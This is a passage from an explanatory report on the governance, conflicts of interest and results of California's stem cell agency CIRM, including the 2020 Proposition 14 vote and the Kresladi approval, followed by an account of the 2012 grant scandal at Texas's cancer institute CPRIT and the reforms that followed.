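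The share fell as CIRM funded a wider range of recipients. By the summer of 2020 Jensen put it at 79 percent, or $2.1 billion of $2.7 billion. The five largest recipients were Stanford and the Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco and Davis campuses of the University of California, all of which had been represented on the board from the beginning.

### The Little Hoover Commission's review

Senators Kuehl and Runner asked the Little Hoover Commission in 2008 to study how CIRM was governed. The commission held a public hearing that November, attended board meetings and interviewed more than a dozen current and former members. It did not consider whether California should fund stem cell research. It approved its report in June 2009 by a vote of 8 to 1.

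The commission found CIRM's way of awarding grants "largely defensible" and thought the appearance of conflict was worse than the reality, but it objected to the board's structure. Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor, told the commission that boards commonly include people with conflicts, but that frequent recusals indicate a structural problem. Kenneth Taymor, a Berkeley law professor who followed CIRM closely, said its meetings had an element of a club dividing up money among its members.

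The board was also unwieldy. It needed 65 percent of its members present to act, and at the December 2008 meeting several left shortly before 10 p.m., so the rest had to put off a round of grants until morning. The president and the chair split authority over the staff. Klein had written such specific qualifications for the chair that he was the only nominee in 2004.

The commission recommended cutting the board to 15 members, four of them with no ties to funded institutions, and shortening all board terms to four years. The governor would appoint 11 members, subject to state Senate confirmation. The commission also wanted CIRM to publish each member's votes and recusals and to try naming all applicants in one round. Connecticut already disclosed applicants' names in its stem cell program. Scientists there had predicted that applicants would withdraw, but none did.

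CIRM (2009) rejected the main proposals. Its lawyer, James Harrison, argued that voters had deliberately chosen a large board for its range of expertise, and that lawmakers could amend Proposition 71 only to further its purposes. The commission had anticipated the second objection and argued that better governance would further those purposes. Courts had given little guidance on the limits of lawmakers' power to amend the measure, and nobody brought a case to test them.

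CIRM had been more flexible about the measure when it suited the board. Early in 2009 the four statewide officials split between two candidates for vice chair, and the board created a second vice chair position so it could elect both. The Institute of Medicine later contrasted this with CIRM's strict reading of the law when outsiders proposed changes.

Lawmakers adopted some of the commission's less contentious ideas in Senate Bill 1064 of 2010 but did not change the board's membership.

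### The Institute of Medicine's review

CIRM itself commissioned the second major review, paying $700,000 to the Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine), a respected adviser on health policy. CIRM's directors hoped the evaluation would help them ask voters for more money. A committee led by Harold Shapiro began work in 2011. It sent board members a questionnaire, interviewed people who had assessed CIRM before and compared the agency with programs in four other states.

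The report, released in December 2012, praised CIRM for distributing more than $1.3 billion quickly and thoughtfully, but criticized the board more harshly than the Little Hoover Commission had. The committee accepted that the board's structure had protected a controversial program from political interference in its early years. But that structure weakened supervision of CIRM, because the board both ran the agency and judged its performance. In a 2011 survey, 90 percent of board members said the board was too involved in management.

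The Institute of Medicine committee defined a conflict of interest as a source of bias, which is different from misconduct. Citing psychology research, it explained that people with a stake in a decision can favor their own side without noticing. It applied this to patient advocates too, since a board member whose relative has a disease may overestimate the value of research on it. The committee said it "did not uncover or search for" improper behavior. This statement is not evidence for or against misconduct by the board, because the committee had not examined individual grants.

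Most board members who answered the questionnaire said personal interests played no part in their work. One said it was "hard to tell" because so many decisions were made in private.

The committee recommended that independent members form a majority of the board, that no institution have a guaranteed seat, and that the board not grow. Board members would no longer serve on the working groups, where other patient advocates would replace them. The president would take over daily management from the chair, and CIRM would extend its conflict rules to cover nonfinancial interests such as a family member's illness.

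### What CIRM changed in 2013

CIRM responded in January 2013 by proposing that the 13 board members from research institutions it funded keep their seats but abstain from all votes on grants, including grants to other institutions. They could still join the discussion, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. This went well beyond the existing rule and made it much harder for universities to trade votes. The California Stem Cell Report noted that the 13 did not include two other members with links to recipients.

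The board kept the reserved seats and did not adopt an independent majority. Some members called the committee's recommendations unrealistic because an initiative was so hard to amend, but they did not ask lawmakers to try. CIRM's chair, Jonathan Thomas, said the change had put questions about financial conflicts "to bed once and for all". A newspaper editorial quoted by the California Stem Cell Report (2013) called the reforms adequate for a temporary agency but an "inadequate patch" for one that might ask voters for more money.

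The genomics round shows both the effect and the limits of the new rule. When the repeated review reached the board in January 2014, only seven of the 29 members could vote, and they voted 6 to 1 for a group led by Stanford. Nobody had been disqualified two years earlier, when the board approved the concept plan for the round.

### A larger board

Klein wrote Proposition 14, the 2020 measure that renewed CIRM's funding, and used it to enlarge the board from 29 members to 35, contrary to the Institute of Medicine's advice. He also specified that approving strategic plans, concept plans and research budgets does not count as a conflict of interest. This gave the board a firmer legal basis for its existing practice but did not fix the underlying problem.

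Soon afterward, the first scientist with CIRM grants joined the board, according to the California Stem Cell Report. CIRM also began publicly listing members with conflicts before its votes. The list for one $48 million round of student training grants included 25 of the 35 members, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell agency lists own board members with conflicts of interest*. About 80 percent of CIRM's awards, by then worth $3 billion, had gone to institutions linked to the board.

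Auditors have found few problems. The first performance audit under the 2010 law, by the accounting firm Moss-Adams in 2012, found that CIRM fully complied with its own policies. In November 2020 the state committee that reviews CIRM's finances considered routine audits that identified no particular problems, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Post Election Media on What's Next* (2020). The committee can recommend changes but not require them, and it skipped its legally required annual meeting in 2018.

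Clean audits are consistent with the two reviews' criticisms. Auditors mainly check whether an agency follows its rules, and CIRM's rules allowed people with conflicts of interest to govern it. The rules for staff are stricter in some respects. CIRM (2025) described a policy, in force since 2005, that goes beyond state law and bars employees from handling a grant if they or a family member also work for the applicant.

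## What CIRM's money produced and the 2020 vote to renew it

Supporters of Proposition 71 told voters in 2004 that $3 billion would bring new treatments, lower health care costs, jobs and royalties. CIRM has since funded a lot of research, but the first approval of a treatment it supported took 21 years, and the state has recovered very little of its money. A narrow majority of voters nevertheless gave the agency another $5.5 billion in 2020.

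### Grants, buildings and training

By March 2026 CIRM had made nearly 1,600 awards, had supported 119 clinical trials and was giving out about $500 million a year, according to Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy*. CIRM's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts the total value of the agency's awards at $4.6 billion as of June 2025. In the 2024–25 fiscal year CIRM approved only $308 million in awards from a budget of $490 million, after it stopped inviting applications while revising its priorities.

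Much of the early money went into buildings and laboratory science. By the end of 2018, CIRM had committed $2.67 billion, about a third of it to early-stage research and a fifth to infrastructure, according to Wei and Rose's *Economic Impacts of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM)* (2019). Ten of the agency's 12 large construction grants began in 2008. That year, universities and institutes committed $430 million of their own money to infrastructure alongside CIRM's $234 million. At the University of Southern California (USC), $27 million from CIRM attracted another $30 million from the Eli and Edythe Broad Foundation. USC Stem Cell, the research center there, says its building exists because of the state grant.

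These buildings let scientists keep research on newer embryonic cell lines apart from anything the federal government had paid for, as President Bush's policy required. President Barack Obama lifted that policy's limits on grants in March 2009, while many of the buildings were still under construction. Those buildings lost part of their original purpose before they opened, but they remained useful for other research.

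More than 4,600 people have taken part in CIRM's training programs, from high school students on paid summer internships to physicians and scientists who already have doctorates. The total is therefore much larger than the number of researchers CIRM has trained, and it also includes people who later left science.

CIRM says it funded its first clinical trial, a test of a treatment on patients, in 2011. The company Geron was testing embryonic stem cells on people with spinal cord injuries, but it abandoned the trial within months to save money. CIRM then moved steadily toward work with patients, and its spending on the clinical program rose from $7 million in 2011 to $112 million in 2018. The number of trials more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, and more than 4,300 patients had enrolled by mid-2025. The agency also supports nine medical centers, called Alpha Clinics, with staff who specialize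 in these trials. The clinics have hosted more than 250 trials, including many that CIRM did not fund.

### Kresladi, the first approved treatment

On March 26, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Kresladi, a gene therapy for severe leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I, which affects about one child in a million. A faulty gene prevents white blood cells from reaching infections, and few children with the disease survive to adulthood without treatment, according to UCLA Health's *FDA approves gene therapy for severe leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I*. A bone marrow transplant can help, but it can cause serious complications, and many children have no matching donor. The FDA approved Kresladi for these children.

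Doctors take blood-forming stem cells from the child, add a working copy of the gene in a laboratory and return the cells to the child, where they produce healthy white blood cells. Because the cells are the child's own, there is no donor tissue for the body to reject.

The trial enrolled nine children between 5 months and 9 years old. Donald Kohn's team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) treated six of them, including three siblings, and hospitals in London and Madrid treated the other three. All nine were alive a year later, none had needed a transplant, and they had far fewer infections serious enough for a hospital stay. The trial was tiny and had no comparison group, but the survival results are still persuasive because the disease is so deadly. Rocket Pharmaceuticals, the New Jersey company that developed Kresladi, must confirm the benefit by following patients for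 longer.

CIRM awarded $5,867,085 for the UCLA trial site, according to CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026). The announcement gives no figure for what others spent, but they must have paid for most of the development. Scientists at University College London and CIEMAT, a Spanish public research center, created the modified virus that carries the gene into the cells. Rocket licensed the treatment, sponsored the trial and took the treatment through FDA review, applying twice because the agency asked for more information about manufacturing in 2024. Companies commonly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to bring a new therapy to approval, which would make CIRM's share a few percent at most.

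CIRM helped somewhat more than the UCLA grant suggests. The agency has given Kohn $69.2 million for related work on other genetic diseases, and the trial took place in one of the clinics the agency supports. The UCLA site also treated two-thirds of the patients. Rocket might have finished the trial without California's money, but probably not as quickly.

In 2004 voters heard that stem cells could help about half of the state's families, but Kresladi has perhaps several hundred potential patients worldwide. It will probably cost millions of dollars per patient, and Rocket planned to make it available in late 2026. The approval earned Rocket a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug. Rocket expected to sell the voucher for $200 million to $300 million and spend the money on other gene therapies, Capitol Weekly reported. CIRM has put $6.8 million into Rocket's related research in California.

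### The rejection of deramiocel

CIRM had hoped for a second approval in 2026, for deramiocel, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease mainly affects boys and gradually destroys the muscles, including the heart. Capricor Therapeutics, a San Diego company, makes deramiocel from donated heart cells, and CIRM had given the company $3.4 million for the treatment.

Capricor first applied for approval of deramiocel in December 2024, citing a study that had stopped enrolling patients early and a follow-up in which everyone received the treatment. The FDA rejected the application on July 9, 2025, because neither provided evidence that the treatment worked. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, said the decision was a surprise and that the company had followed the agency's guidance, according to BioPharma Dive.

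Capricor then reapplied with results from a larger trial of 106 people, in which researchers randomly assigned patients to the therapy or a placebo. The FDA later questioned whether the researchers had kept the assignments secret and settled their statistical methods in advance, as they were supposed to. On July 29, 2026, an FDA advisory panel voted 9 to 3 that the results did not show "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, according to *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026).

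The company submitted two years of follow-up data and asked for approval to treat weakness in the arms instead of heart disease. On November 20, two days before its deadline, the FDA announced a second rejection and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. The agency said that Capricor had broken the rules on secrecy and changed its statistical plan after the fact. The improvement in arm function was statistically significant under the revised method but not under the original one, according to a Taiwanese news report, 范 (2026), in *裘馨氏症細胞療法 FDA拒准上市*.

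Capricor stands by its data. *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reports that Marbán has also said the company never received a regulatory letter that the FDA described. Kresladi remains the only approved treatment that CIRM counts as its own.

### Is one approval a failure?

In 2011 K. Lloyd Billingsley of the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, called CIRM "a bust at its original mission" and noted that the federal government had begun to fund embryonic stem cell research again. John Moorlach, the state senator who tried to repeal CIRM's constitutional article, called the agency a "boondoggle" in 2019 and argued that the private sector should pay for such research. Jensen's *California Stem Cell Health Dividends* (2019) records both views.

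CIRM's supporters reply that new therapies take decades. Kohn, for example, had worked on gene therapies for children's immune diseases for more than 30 years before the FDA approved one. CIRM's clinical program is also younger than the agency. More than half of its trials began after 2019, and many are still running.

By one 2018 estimate, about 86 percent of trials never lead to a product. At that rate, CIRM's 119 trials would eventually yield about 17 products, or fewer if several trials test the same treatment. One approval by 2026 is a slow start, but it is too early to call the program a scientific failure. The promises made in 2004 are harder to defend, because experts already knew how long such work takes.

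The number of approvals also understates the medical benefit. Kohn developed another gene therapy, for a fatal immune disorder often called "bubble baby" disease, with $52 million from CIRM. Orchard Therapeutics, a British company, planned in 2019 to seek FDA approval for it, but later dropped the treatment and returned the rights to UCLA. Results published in October 2025 showed that it had succeeded in 95 percent of the 62 children treated. Kohn told UCLA Health that the main obstacle to more such therapies is now commercial investment. A state can therefore pay for successful research on a very rare disease and still not get a product that patients can obtain.

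Treatments for more common conditions are at an earlier stage. Neurona Therapeutics, a CIRM-funded company in South San Francisco, injects nerve cells grown from stem cells into the brains of people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. According to CIRM, patients in the first trial had fewer and milder seizures. The company plans a larger trial to test whether the treatment works.

### What the economic studies measured

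CIRM has often cited its effect on California's economy. In October 2019, as it was running out of money and Klein was preparing to go back to voters, the agency released a study by USC economists Dan Wei and Adam Rose. They credited CIRM with $10.7 billion in additional sales in California, 56,549 jobs and $641 million in state and local taxes.

CIRM paid $206,000 for this study and a companion study on health. It had approached four organizations, and three declined. The contract gave USC control of the content, an improvement on the arrangement for a $300,000 economic study released in 2011, for which CIRM had sought a contractor to carry out "a vibrant and aggressive strategy" in support of its goals.

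Wei and Rose used an input-output model, which represents the economy as a table of what each industry buys from every other. When a university receives a grant, it pays wages and buys equipment. The equipment supplier buys parts, and the employees of both spend their wages at local businesses. The model adds up all these rounds of spending. In matrix form:

x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here d is the new spending in each industry, x is the total output needed to supply it, I is the identity matrix, and each entry in A is the amount one industry buys from another per dollar of its own output. If every dollar spent led to another 50 cents spent within the state, the rounds of spending would add up to $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 and so on, or $2 in total. The calculation excludes money spent outside California.

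The result depends heavily on which spending the researchers enter at the start. Wei and Rose included much more than CIRM's grants:

| Spending entered in the model | Amount |
|---|---|
| CIRM grants | $2.67 billion |
| Private investment in CIRM-supported projects | $1.64 billion |
| Matching money from grant recipients | $1.00 billion |
| Later grants to the same researchers from other funders | $0.32 billion |
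| Outside trials at the Alpha Clinics | $0.01 billion |

The estimate also includes CIRM's running costs. The grants themselves account for slightly less than half of the estimated effect. The rest depends on the assumption that the other money would not have arrived without CIRM, which is doubtful for at least some of it. Investors had their own reasons to back promising companies, and a strong scientist who won a CIRM grant might well have won others anyway.

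An input-output model cannot settle this, because it traces spending but cannot show what would have happened without it. California could have borrowed for something else, or taxed its residents less and let them spend the money. Many of the scientists would have had other jobs. Moorlach said that giving $3 billion to anyone would produce the same figures. He exaggerated a little, since some industries buy more of their supplies within the state than others, but any large spending program looks good by this method. Marc Joffe of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, noted that backers of California's troubled high-speed rail project had released similar studies.

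The estimate is most believable for the construction grants of 2008 to 2010, when the recession had left many building workers without jobs. The employment figure is also easy to misread, because models of this kind usually count a job that lasts ten years as ten jobs. If Wei and Rose did the same, 56,549 jobs would mean roughly 4,000 in a typical year, in a state with about 18 million workers. The Institute of Medicine reported a similar number in 2012, estimating that CIRM's spending supported about 3,400 jobs. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably estimate the agency's long-term effect on tax revenue or health care costs.

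Even at face value, the $641 million in state and local taxes was about a fifth of the $3 billion the state had borrowed, so the study does not support the idea that the program paid for itself.

In the companion study, Bryan Tysinger and colleagues at USC simulated the future health of older Californians and calculated that halving new cases of diabetes, stroke and several cancers would be worth almost $900 billion by 2050. A 10 percent reduction would be worth $175 billion. The researchers assumed these reductions and did not estimate the chance that CIRM's grants would bring them about, so the figures show how costly the diseases are, not what CIRM is likely to achieve. A later paper from the USC Schaeffer Center used the same simulation to argue for public investment in stem cell research.

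A better test would compare California with similar states that had no such program, as some studies of scientific publications have tried to do. States have paid for many science programs to promote economic growth, but *Sub-national technology policy and commerce*, a journal article about CIRM, found that researchers had evaluated few of them. CIRM still presents the 2019 figures as results in *Impact Across California*, on its website, next to a claim of more than $25 billion in outside investment.

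### Royalties

The state's share of royalties has been the clearest disappointment. The 2004 campaign had said California could receive $1.1 billion, but by the 2020 election the state had received well under $1 million.

The sum is small because companies owe royalties only once they sell a product, and they have had little to sell. Universities share their license income with the state only above a threshold. CIRM's 2025 annual report counts jobs, trials and trainees but includes no royalty income. Kresladi is unlikely to add much because few people need it.

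Joe Rodota, who had worked for two Republican governors, proposed instead that companies give the University of California shares in return for public money, so the public would gain when investors did. The state could then have profited from a company's sale or stock offering even if the company's treatment never reached patients. It would also have held shares in many companies that failed.

### Klein's second campaign

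CIRM stopped taking new applications in July 2019 because it had committed nearly all of its $3 billion bond authorization. By October it had only a few million dollars left for research, Allday reported in the San Francisco Chronicle. Existing projects continued, and in the spring of 2020 the agency found $5 million for research on COVID-19. But scientists with new ideas had to look elsewhere for funding for well over a year.

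Klein led the campaign for his renewal measure. The pandemic interrupted signature gathering in March 2020, but the campaign still collected more than the 623,212 signatures it needed, and the measure went on the November ballot as Proposition 14.

Supporters of the measure raised more than $15 million, much of it from Klein, while opponents reported almost nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom, the governing board of the University of California and many patient groups endorsed it. They argued that CIRM had dozens of trials under way and that losing funding would interrupt treatments just as they reached patients.

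The opponents had some serious arguments. Jeff Sheehy, a patient advocate who had served on CIRM's board since its early years, opposed the measure because the federal government now supported stem cell research and California had more pressing needs. That spring the state had projected a $54 billion budget gap. Joffe did not object to CIRM itself, but he did not want future taxpayers to pay for it. He thought California should borrow only for well-planned infrastructure.

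The measure passed with 51.1 percent of the certified vote, a margin of fewer than 400,000 votes out of almost 17 million. Support had fallen eight percentage points since 2004. The original case for the agency was weaker now that federal money was available, and the campaign could not point to an approved treatment. Still, even a narrow win for medical research in a recession was notable, because voters had rejected a $15 billion school bond eight months earlier. But the measure faced little organized opposition, so the vote is a poor guide to how a similar one would do against a well-funded opposition campaign.

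### What Proposition 14 changed

| | Proposition 71 (2004) | Proposition 14 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds authorized | $3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Most the state may borrow in a year | $350 million | $540 million |
| Reserved for diseases of the brain and nervous system | Nothing | At least $1.5 billion |
| Use of the state's royalties | General Fund | Helping patients pay for treatments |
| Board members | 29 | 35 |

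The yearly cap spreads the borrowing over more than ten years. It protects the state from a sudden rise in debt and prevents CIRM from committing all its money in a few popular rounds of grants.

The reserve for brain disease covers conditions such as Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, stroke and epilepsy. These conditions are common and have few good treatments, so the reserve gave many more families a reason to support the measure. It also limits the agency's freedom to choose projects on scientific merit alone. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, 59 percent of the agency's research awards went to work on the brain and nervous system.

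Proposition 14 also responded to the worry that Californians would fund treatments they could not afford. It created a working group on access and affordability and allowed CIRM to hire up to 15 people for this work. In 2024 CIRM approved $2.5 million for a program that helps trial participants with travel, meals and lodging. This makes it easier to join a trial but does little about the price of an approved therapy. The new rule on royalties could help with that if the state ever receives a significant amount. Under the same rule, royalties will no longer help the General Fund repay the bonds, a benefit Klein had cited in 2004 as one argument for borrowing.

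### How long the money will last

CIRM had $3.86 billion left in 2024, including $1.14 billion for brain disease. The board's goals for this money include bringing four to seven treatments for rare diseases to the point of applying for FDA approval and 15 to 20 other therapies to late-stage trials. Competition for grants has grown as the Trump administration has cut back federal research. In one round in 2025, 327 researchers applied and CIRM approved 24 awards.

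The agency has also become more selective about trials. In September 2026 its board rejected a $12 million proposal from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, to treat Fanconi anemia, a very rare inherited disease, before birth. Scientific reviewers had scored it 90 out of 100. CIRM's staff objected that the trial could reach too few patients and that the grant would not advance the treatment far enough to attract other funders, according to Jensen (2026), in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*. Only 11 of the 35 board members could vote, and nine of them sided with the staff. The decision makes sense for an agency that needs more approved products, but the objection about patient numbers could also have been made to the trial that led to Kresladi.

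At that point CIRM expected to have $1.054 billion left for clinical work. Once its money is gone, it will need another ballot measure to continue. If it spends about $500 million a year, the $3.86 billion it had in 2024 will run out in about 2032.

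## The 2012 grant scandal at the Texas cancer institute

Unlike CIRM's board, CPRIT's governing committee included no grant recipients, but CPRIT had a worse scandal. Between 2010 and 2012 it awarded about $56 million to three projects that its expert reviewers had never assessed or had not clearly endorsed. Its chief scientist and many of its reviewers quit, state leaders froze its grants, and prosecutors charged one of its executives with a felony. The legislature rebuilt the agency within months, using powers that California's lawmakers do not have over CIRM.

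### A bond program tied to the state budget

Governor Rick Perry proposed a multibillion-dollar cancer program in his 2007 State of the State speech. Lance Armstrong, the cyclist and cancer survivor, supported it, and most lawmakers were eager to co-sponsor it, according to the Texas Tribune's *Agenda Texas*. The House passed the proposed constitutional amendment 109 to 26 (Texas Legislature, *H.J.R. No. 90*, 2007).

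Lawmakers briefly debated whether to borrow the $3 billion or pay $300 million a year from general revenue for ten years. Texas had a budget surplus, and borrowing would add about $1.6 billion in interest. According to a Texas Legislative Council analysis, supporters of the bonds argued that top researchers would move to Texas only for a long-term commitment. Ron Trowbridge, who worked against the measure with the conservative group Empower Texans, predicted that politics would decide who got the money. Voters approved the measure in November as Proposition 15, by 668,543 votes to 419,709, according to the Texas Secretary of State. Fewer than 9 percent of registered voters took part.

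The amendment requires the legislature to establish CPRIT but leaves the agency's committee, staff and review rules almost entirely to ordinary law. It also protects bondholders better than researchers. Section 67 of Article III of *The Texas Constitution* makes the money to repay CPRIT's bonds available automatically each year, before lawmakers write a budget, but has no similar provision for the bond proceeds, which pay for the grants.

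The bond proceeds go into accounts in the state treasury. The state cannot withdraw money without a specific appropriation, and no appropriation may last longer than two years, according to FindLaw's *Constitution of the State of Texas 1876 Art. 8, § 6*. In 2007, some critics wanted the amendment to define the legislature's role in appropriating the proceeds. Supporters saw no need, because the 2008–09 budget already appropriated bond proceeds to whichever agency's account received them, according to the House Research Organization of the Texas House. But that budget covered only two years, so its provision could not bind later legislatures.

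CPRIT asks for its bond money in every budget, though a lawyer could argue that it has more independence than this, since Section 67 lets it use the proceeds "notwithstanding any other provision" of the constitution. CPRIT requested $600 million for 2026–27, the most the constitution allows over two years, according to the Legislative Budget Board's *Summary of Budget Recommendations* (2025). Texas lawmakers decide every two years whether CPRIT can spend the money, while CIRM has a continuous appropriation and never has to ask.

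State leaders also controlled who ran the agency. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House each appointed three members of the 11-member oversight committee that governed CPRIT. The attorney general and the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, filled the other two seats themselves or sent a designee.

### How CPRIT was supposed to choose projects

Panels of cancer experts, who could live outside Texas, scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. A scientific review council then recommended research grants. CPRIT also gave "commercialization" grants to companies developing treatments, and these required more checks. Reviewers were supposed to assess the science and the business plan, investigate the company's affairs (due diligence) and confirm that it owned the rights to its discoveries.

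The recommendations went to CPRIT's executive director, Bill Gimson, who drew up a list of projects for the oversight committee. State law required the committee to fund the projects in the order he listed them unless two-thirds of its members voted to disregard a recommendation. A project on Gimson's list was therefore almost certain to be funded. The committee also heard about the reviewers' work through him and his staff, so it could easily miss that a project had skipped a review.

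### The Houston incubator and the resignations

In March 2012 CPRIT approved a commercialization grant for a Houston biotechnology incubator meant to turn laboratory discoveries into new drugs. The recipients were the Houston-Area Translational Research Consortium and the Institute for Applied Cancer Science, part of the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center. *An Audit Report on Grant Management* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2013) puts the award at $20 million, though most news reports gave $18 million.

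Neither the consortium's application nor the institute's research proposal had gone through scientific, due diligence or intellectual property review. Gimson recommended the grant anyway. Jerald Cobbs, CPRIT's chief commercialization officer, was also "a key player" in the award, according to The Cancer Letter (2013), a newsletter on cancer research and policy. CPRIT withdrew the award in May 2012, after the institute asked to resubmit its proposal for scientific and commercial review.

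Alfred Gilman, CPRIT's chief scientific officer, had by then decided to leave. He objected that the agency had approved a large grant for scientific work without asking scientists to judge it. Gilman had won a Nobel Prize for research on how cells respond to signals, and his reputation had helped CPRIT recruit leading scientists as reviewers. He left in October 2012. Phillip Sharp, the Nobel laureate who led the scientific review council, resigned that month, as did most of the council and many other reviewers.

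The loss was especially damaging because CPRIT depended on outside experts to show that it awarded money on merit. State Representative Garnet Coleman, a Houston Democrat, said the public needed to know that the money was not "going down a rat's hole or steered toward certain companies" (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Texas Cancer Agency Fights Controversy*, 2012). By then Texas had paid out $755 million.

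### Peloton Therapeutics

In November 2012 an internal review uncovered a more serious failure. CPRIT had awarded one of its first grants, $11 million in 2010, to Peloton Therapeutics, a Dallas company then called Damascus Pharmaceuticals. No one had reviewed the application's science or business plan, or the company's affairs or intellectual property.

Cobbs was responsible for managing the review of company applications. Gimson put Peloton on his list of recommendations, and the oversight committee approved it. CPRIT said the company did not know its application had skipped the normal process, according to the Associated Press' *Reeling Texas cancer agency OK’d faulty $11M award*. Cobbs resigned that month.

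CPRIT stopped paying Peloton and sent its application for the review it should have had two years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *CPRIT Halts Funding to Dallas Company*. The state kept its right to a share of the company's revenue, which became valuable when Peloton's research led to an approved cancer drug. Nobody could have known in 2010 that the research would produce one, and the drug's success does not excuse the missing review.

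### The freeze and the state audit

Perry, Lieutenant Governor David Dewhurst and House Speaker Joe Straus called for a halt to new grants in December 2012, and CPRIT complied. They did not need a new law, because together they had appointed nine of the 11 committee members and the legislature would soon decide whether to fund the agency again. Gimson resigned the same month.

Prosecutors in the Public Integrity Unit of Travis County, which includes Austin, opened a criminal investigation soon after CPRIT disclosed the Peloton error. The attorney general began a civil investigation, even though his office had a seat on the committee that approved the grants.

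State auditors had been examining CPRIT since June 2012. Their January 2013 report covers the Houston and Peloton awards and a third, CPRIT's largest, which gave $25.2 million to the Statewide Clinical Trials Network of Texas (CTNeT). The network was meant to help hospitals across the state run cancer trials together.

CPRIT originally awarded the money to M.D. Anderson in June 2010, but in September it signed the grant agreement with CTNeT, which had not existed until August. The auditors could not establish what had allowed CPRIT to transfer the award. This application did go through peer review, but it received a mediocre score of 4.64. Of 44 other applications the auditors checked, nine had better scores, from 3.93 to 4.40, but received no funding. Gimson had recommended the project, but CPRIT had no record that its scientific review council had done so.

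CPRIT's leaders then helped run CTNeT, which they were supposed to supervise. Gimson and the oversight committee's chair and vice chair interviewed and hired CTNeT's chief operating officer before signing the grant agreement. The auditors found that CPRIT's executive director and chief scientific officer were on CTNeT's board. Gilman had been chief scientific officer until October, which complicates the story of scientists defending standards against administrators.

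CPRIT paid CTNeT $6.8 million in advance, although the contract allowed only reimbursement of money already spent. The constitution's matching rule also required CTNeT to provide $12.6 million of its own for the project, which it failed to do. CPRIT accepted promises from M.D. Anderson and Baylor College of Medicine to cover this share, but CTNeT never received their money. In the first year, 98 percent of CTNeT's revenue came from CPRIT. The network collapsed the day after the audit came out, and prosecutors extended their investigation to its grant.

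The auditors also found weak controls on ordinary grants:

- CPRIT lacked documents such as invoices and time sheets for 85 of the 101 reimbursements they tested.
- Grantees had not submitted 12 of 20 required progress reports.
- M.D. Anderson, Baylor and the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, which together held awards worth $402 million, had counted their general cancer research budgets as matching funds. They had not dedicated the money to the projects CPRIT was funding.
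- The managers in charge of peer review had offices on the campuses of institutions that received grants.
- A private foundation raised money for CPRIT without telling the agency who its donors were, so CPRIT could not be sure that it was not giving them grants.

The audit did not show that CPRIT generally ignored its reviewers. The auditors compared the scores of 218 applications with CPRIT's decisions and found only four whose scores did not fit a recommendation for funding. However, the sample covered about 6 percent of all applications, and CPRIT had not recorded the other reasons for its reviewers' recommendations. The audit is strong evidence of poor management and of serious errors in three large awards, but it does not show how many weaker applicants benefited from favoritism.

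### The legislature's choice

CPRIT had little protection from the legislature, and this now put the whole program at risk. In January 2013, both chambers published draft budgets that cut all of CPRIT's funding, according to the Texas Tribune (2013). If the legislature had left CPRIT out of the final budget, the constitution would still have required Texas to repay investors, but CPRIT could not have made new grants and the research program would in practice have ended.

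Under its statute, CPRIT would be abolished in September 2021 unless lawmakers renewed it. Another proposal, Senator Wendy Davis's *S.B. No. 386*, would have moved that date to 2015 and forced an early decision on the agency's future. Trowbridge wanted lawmakers to close CPRIT altogether because he expected political favoritism to return whatever rules they passed.

The Baylor Lariat reported that Straus called the audit a reminder that the agency was "in need of significant change". He and most other lawmakers preferred to reform the agency. They restored the money in the final budget and passed Senate Bill 149, sponsored by Senator Jane Nelson, who had also sponsored the original amendment.

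The law ended the terms of the entire oversight committee on the day it took effect. The three state leaders then appointed a new one. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2013) sets out how the law changed the process:

| | Before the reform | Under Senate Bill 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight committee | 11 members, including the attorney general and comptroller or their designees | Nine members, all appointed by the three leaders |
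| Who receives the reviewers' ranking | The executive director | A five-member program integration committee and the oversight committee |
| Oversight committee's vote | Two-thirds to disregard a recommendation | Two-thirds to approve a recommendation |
| Evidence of review | No sworn statement | An affidavit from the chief executive for each recommended award |
| Committee members' ownership of companies receiving grants | Up to 5 percent | None |

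The most important change was that the executive director no longer controlled what the oversight committee saw. Reviewers now send their scores and ranked list to both the oversight committee and the program integration committee, which consists of CPRIT's chief executive, three of its senior officers and the state health commissioner. The program integration committee recommends projects by majority vote and must base its choices substantially on the reviewers' list. Its members may not discuss a recommendation with the oversight committee until they have submitted the required documents.

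For each recommended project, the chief executive must give a sworn account of the peer review, the score and any due diligence. A new chief compliance officer attends the program integration committee's meetings and checks that every proposal meets the rules before the oversight committee votes. If the oversight committee rejects a recommendation, it must record the reason in its minutes. Several people would now have to overlook a missing review, and at least one of them would have sworn that it took place.

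Lawmakers also made the conflict-of-interest rules much stricter, basing them on those of the National Institutes of Health and applying them to committee members, reviewers and staff. Conflicts include a job or board seat with an applicant, a possible financial gain, work with a project's leading scientists, and a long-running scientific dispute with one of them. Close relatives' interests count too. Anyone with a conflict must disclose it, recuse themselves and give up access to information about the application. The oversight committee can waive the rules in exceptional circumstances, but only by a public vote, and CPRIT must report each waiver to state leaders.

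Other provisions responded directly to the audit. CPRIT employees can no longer have offices in grantees' buildings or sit on grantees' boards, as the agency's leaders had done at CTNeT. CPRIT may not fund anyone who has donated to it or its supporting foundation, and the compliance officer must check each applicant against the donor list twice. Oversight committee members must disclose their larger political contributions.

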